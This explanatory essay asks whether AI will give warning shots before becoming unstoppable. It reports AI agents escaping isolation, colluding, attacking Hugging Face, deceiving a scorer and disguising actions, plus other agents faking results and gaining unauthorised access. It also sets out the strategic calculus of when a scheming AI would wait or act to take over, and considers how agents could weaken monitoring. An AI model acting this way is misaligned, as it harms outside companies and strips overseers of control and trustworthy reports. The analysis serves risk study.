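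Developers have not yet agreed on a capability level at which to stop. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Six US companies signed a White House accord in September, whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *AISN #83*. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones CNA lists is a ceiling on capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to start their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

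The limits OpenAI has in mind might not keep AI near human level. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He would raise the limit as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. AI would then stop at a series of levels above human level, staying at each until developers had met the conditions for going on.

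A long, internationally agreed slowdown could still change the odds greatly. Alexander's figures for the office-work band assume no international pause, but he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before AI is too powerful to stop. He thinks a pause would work better as slow, monitored training than as a complete halt, and that it could gain 20 to 50 years. If a quarter of such pauses began while AI was in the office-work band, and each kept it there 20 years longer, the average stay would rise by two years (0.4 × 0.25 × 20), on top of the five or more years that his other figures imply. The one-quarter share is only an assumption, and negotiators could aim to raise it only if they could tell when AI was in the band.

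## Whether AI will give a warning before it is too strong to stop

Governments might be more willing to slow AI down if an AI had already done something frightening and people had stopped it. People who study AI risk call a harmful or alarming act by an AI a "warning shot" if people contain it and it moves them to respond. A warning shot can happen only if AI passes through a range of capability in which it is strong enough to alarm people but weak enough for them to stop.

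In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 26 March, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued against expecting such a warning. He imagined an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world, but people stop it when it has got no further than North Korea. He thought this implausible because only "a very narrow range of AI capability" separates an AI too stupid to do frightening damage from one too smart to fail at a takeover. He added that an AI inside the range would probably realise this and wait instead of taking the risk.

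If AI ever becomes able to take over, it will almost certainly have passed through this range first, so what matters is whether something alarming happens on the way. If alarming acts come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and AI stays in the range for T years, then

P(at least one alarming act) = 1 − e^(−λT)

People also need time to respond. If they need six months, T − 0.5 takes the place of T.

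| Time in the range | Alarming acts a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of one at least six months before AI can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 6 months | 1 | 39% | 0% |
| 6 months | 10 | 99% | 0% |
| 4 years | 0.1 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 years | 1 | 98% | 97% |

These rates are only illustrative. Kokotajlo's premise that the range is narrow makes T small, and the premise that AI would be patient makes λ small. Patience matters more to whether a warning comes at all. AI that acted rashly ten times a year would almost certainly give a warning even if crossing the range took only six months, though the warning might come too late. If AI always waited, there would be no warning even if crossing the range took decades.

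### How wide the range is

One commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the range was narrow for humans. Plenty of people can kill, or frighten a whole country, without being able to take one over. Kokotajlo answered that it was narrow for humans too, because almost nobody could get close to taking over the world, and very few of those who could would be reckless enough to try.

Kokotajlo and the commenter were using different lower thresholds. Kokotajlo counted an event as a warning shot only if it convinced more than half of the people who were then sceptical about the danger. The commenter thought this standard so strict that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would almost have to attempt a takeover to meet it, since sceptics could dismiss an AI that embezzled money as an isolated case. But he agreed that lesser failures might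 persuade a tenth of sceptics. He also conceded that it had been unfair to require a single event, because a series of minor ones could convince most sceptics just as well and was much more likely.

These concessions widen the range considerably, because they lower the level at which AI becomes alarming without changing the level at which it becomes unstoppable. A participant in a related online discussion gave odds for increasingly severe warnings, assuming that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI capable of deliberately causing that much damage was doing a significant amount of work.

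| Severity | Example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from everyone who might stop it | 60% |
| Attempted takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

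These odds are one person's guesses, and that person chose 20% mostly out of reluctance to give an extreme figure for something so uncertain. Still, on these odds a warning could be almost certain or quite unlikely, depending on what counts as a warning.

Capability alone doesn't determine how alarming an event is. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. A fairly weak AI that stopped people from buying petrol could cause more alarm than a stronger one that broke into something few people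 had heard of.

### Whether an AI would wait

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger gives a reason to expect that AI will not turn on people until it is too strong to stop. He thinks the first advanced AI systems will probably be very similar to one another. If they are deceptive and their developers fail to notice, they could coordinate fairly easily and act together when it is too late for people to recover.

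A critic objected that this required a sudden jump, from AI that could barely deceive anyone to AI that could carry out a coordinated betrayal. A defender of Hubinger's view replied that it required only that abilities arrive in a certain order. Suppose AI's abilities all improve gradually, but it becomes good at deceiving people and at judging whether a takeover would succeed before it becomes able to take over. It will then wait until an attempt is likely to succeed, so its first attempt will probably succeed. The defender compared this to a mutiny. A crew's discontent and strength may grow steadily for months, but the captain hears nothing because the sailors keep quiet until they can win.

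The critic accepted that this could happen with an attempted takeover, but expected AI to be caught in plenty of smaller deceptions first, as humans are. They still disagreed about how developers and governments would react. The defender thought small deceptions would make them only moderately more careful, while the critic thought they would become much more careful.

AI may not gain abilities in the order the defender described. It has acquired other abilities in an unexpected order, and it might become able to do great damage before it can judge its own chances of success. Another commenter argued that the first AI to attempt a takeover would probably be one that overrated itself, and compared this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

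Suppose ten AI systems have the same real chance of success, which rises by five percentage points a month, and each acts once it believes its chance is 80%. A system that judges its chance correctly will fail 20% of the time. If the ten systems make independent errors, spread evenly between 20 points too low and 20 points too high, the most overconfident system will overestimate its chance by about 16 points on average. It will act when its real chance is about 64% and fail about 36% of the time, having acted about three months earlier than an accurate system.

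Hubinger's point about similarity weakens this argument. Ten copies of one model would probably all make the same error, and their estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high, so the first attempt would again fail only about one time in five. Another reply to the commenter said that the companies try to prevent such attempts. If they block the early ones, the first to get past them may come from a much stronger AI. In the example, if a company blocked every attempt until the real chance of success reached 90%, the first unblocked attempt would have only a one in ten chance of failing. A blocked attempt could also serve as a warning, but only if the company noticed it and told others.

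Some AI systems might have a reason to act early even if they judged their chances correctly. Developers replace their models often, and a model that expects a successor with different goals may never get a better opportunity. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance if it waits, and s the chance that it, or a successor with the same goals, will still be running by then. If it cares only about succeeding, it does better to act now when

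p > s × q

An AI with a 10% chance of success now, an 80% chance in a year and a 10% chance (s) of lasting that long should act now, because waiting gives it only an 8% chance. It would then fail nine times in ten. But a model that expected to influence its successor's goals would have a higher s and more reason to wait. In the warning scenario Kokotajlo found most plausible, an AI inside the range would similarly gamble on a 1% chance because it had little to gain from waiting. He put the chance of something like this happening at about 5%.

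Kokotajlo thought it less likely that a warning would come from an AI defeating itself. One commenter imagined a dangerous AI that might destroy the data centre it depended on because it did not understand that it ran on a physical machine. The commenter put the chance of a warning from failures of this general kind at 2% to 10%. Hobson (2020), in *Comment on 'What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?'*, considered an AI that cared only about the next hour and might therefore choose a quick, self-destructive plan over a slower one that nobody could survive. Kokotajlo put the chance of such scenarios at less than 1%, because an AI capable of so much damage could probably also avoid the mistake.

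Even frequent early failures would not guarantee a warning from the most dangerous systems. The commenter who had asked about human beings expected AI employees to embezzle and AI assistants to threaten their users, but also expected developers to eliminate such failures one by one until only the patient and treacherous ones were left. How useful the earlier failures were as warnings would depend on how willing people were to generalise from them.

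### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Events have since tested part of the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security problems, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

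Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible. It found the evidence on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk and his colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents already had a general way of producing the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer honestly. Many news reports instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Some risked failing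 their own tests to get information for the group. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained actions that an agent had disguised, though all the examples they found were small.

This is good evidence against the premise that the range is narrow, at least if a break-in at a real company counts as frightening. The agents did serious harm, but they lost their access when one company shut them out, so they were far from unstoppable. AI had therefore entered the range by July at the latest. If no AI could take over the world in December, AI had by then been in the range for at least five months. It is hard to be sure that none could, because an AI that was already strong enough and was waiting for a better moment might behave just like one that was too weak.

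Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the remaining distance may be short. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She was judging the scale of the agents' cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness, not their power. She expected that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control how it developed AI.

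If Cotra is right about the pace, AI could cross the range quickly even if it covers a wide span of capability. The agents of July 2026 would be far more capable than those of early 2026. But Cotra did not predict a takeover within six months, and the later steps could take much longer.

The attack is much weaker evidence about whether an AI seeking power would wait. These agents were trying to pass a test, and they had no evident plan that waiting would have helped. They tried to deceive the scorer rather than people, and left their reasoning where investigators could read it. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. So in July AI did large-scale harm before it consistently hid its behaviour from people, but it may have had no reason to hide rather than been unable to.

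The investigators also did not try to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The terms they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover that question, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. To analyse more than a thousand very long records, the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### When an alarming act changes little

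Forlini reports that OpenAI responded to the attack by strengthening its monitoring and the isolation of models under test. The company also let outside investigators read its agents' private reasoning. METR then called for independent investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

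This was a warning shot in the ordinary sense, and Cotra calls it a major one. She fears it may also be the last clear one, since later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they found. The response does not show that it changed most sceptics' minds, which was Kokotajlo's original standard for a warning shot. The warning also did not prevent a repetition, since another OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the internet in September.

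Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had doubted that such events would change much. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 AI systems had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Each case was easy to dismiss because it happened only some of the time and in an artificial setting. They argue that when AI tries a little harder next time, this behavior will no longer be news.

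They also argue that alarm will not grow in proportion to danger. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. A disaster that people survive will almost necessarily come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so the survivors may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

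The events of July fit this account only in part. The agents harmed a real company outside the laboratory, and the harm was taken seriously. But the changes Forlini describes were designed to make testing more secure, rather than to limit how capable AI becomes. People might respond to a severe AI cyberattack in the same way, by demanding more AI for defence. Most people also don't rely on Hugging Face, so the attack was less likely to alarm the public than the closure of a fuel pipeline.

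Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with fields where people have learned from disasters. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in that way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The METR and Redwood investigation found a partial explanation in the agents' written reasoning, which revealed why they attacked, but it did not examine how their training had made them willing to do so.

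Even an event that kills millions of people may not lead to the obvious reform. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts wanted to end experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. As of August 2025, that work was still largely unrestricted around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States responded drastically by invading Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some members of the US government already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning will lead to limits on superintelligence only if people in government have prepared for those limits beforehand.

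Preparation would change the odds of an adequate response even if it had no effect on how AI behaved. Suppose AI will commit four alarming acts before it becomes too strong to stop, and each has a 20% chance of producing an adequate response. If those chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one act will produce one. If better preparation raised each chance to 40%, the overall chance would be 87%. But if people grow used to such events, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, later acts will have less effect than the first, and both overall figures will be too high.
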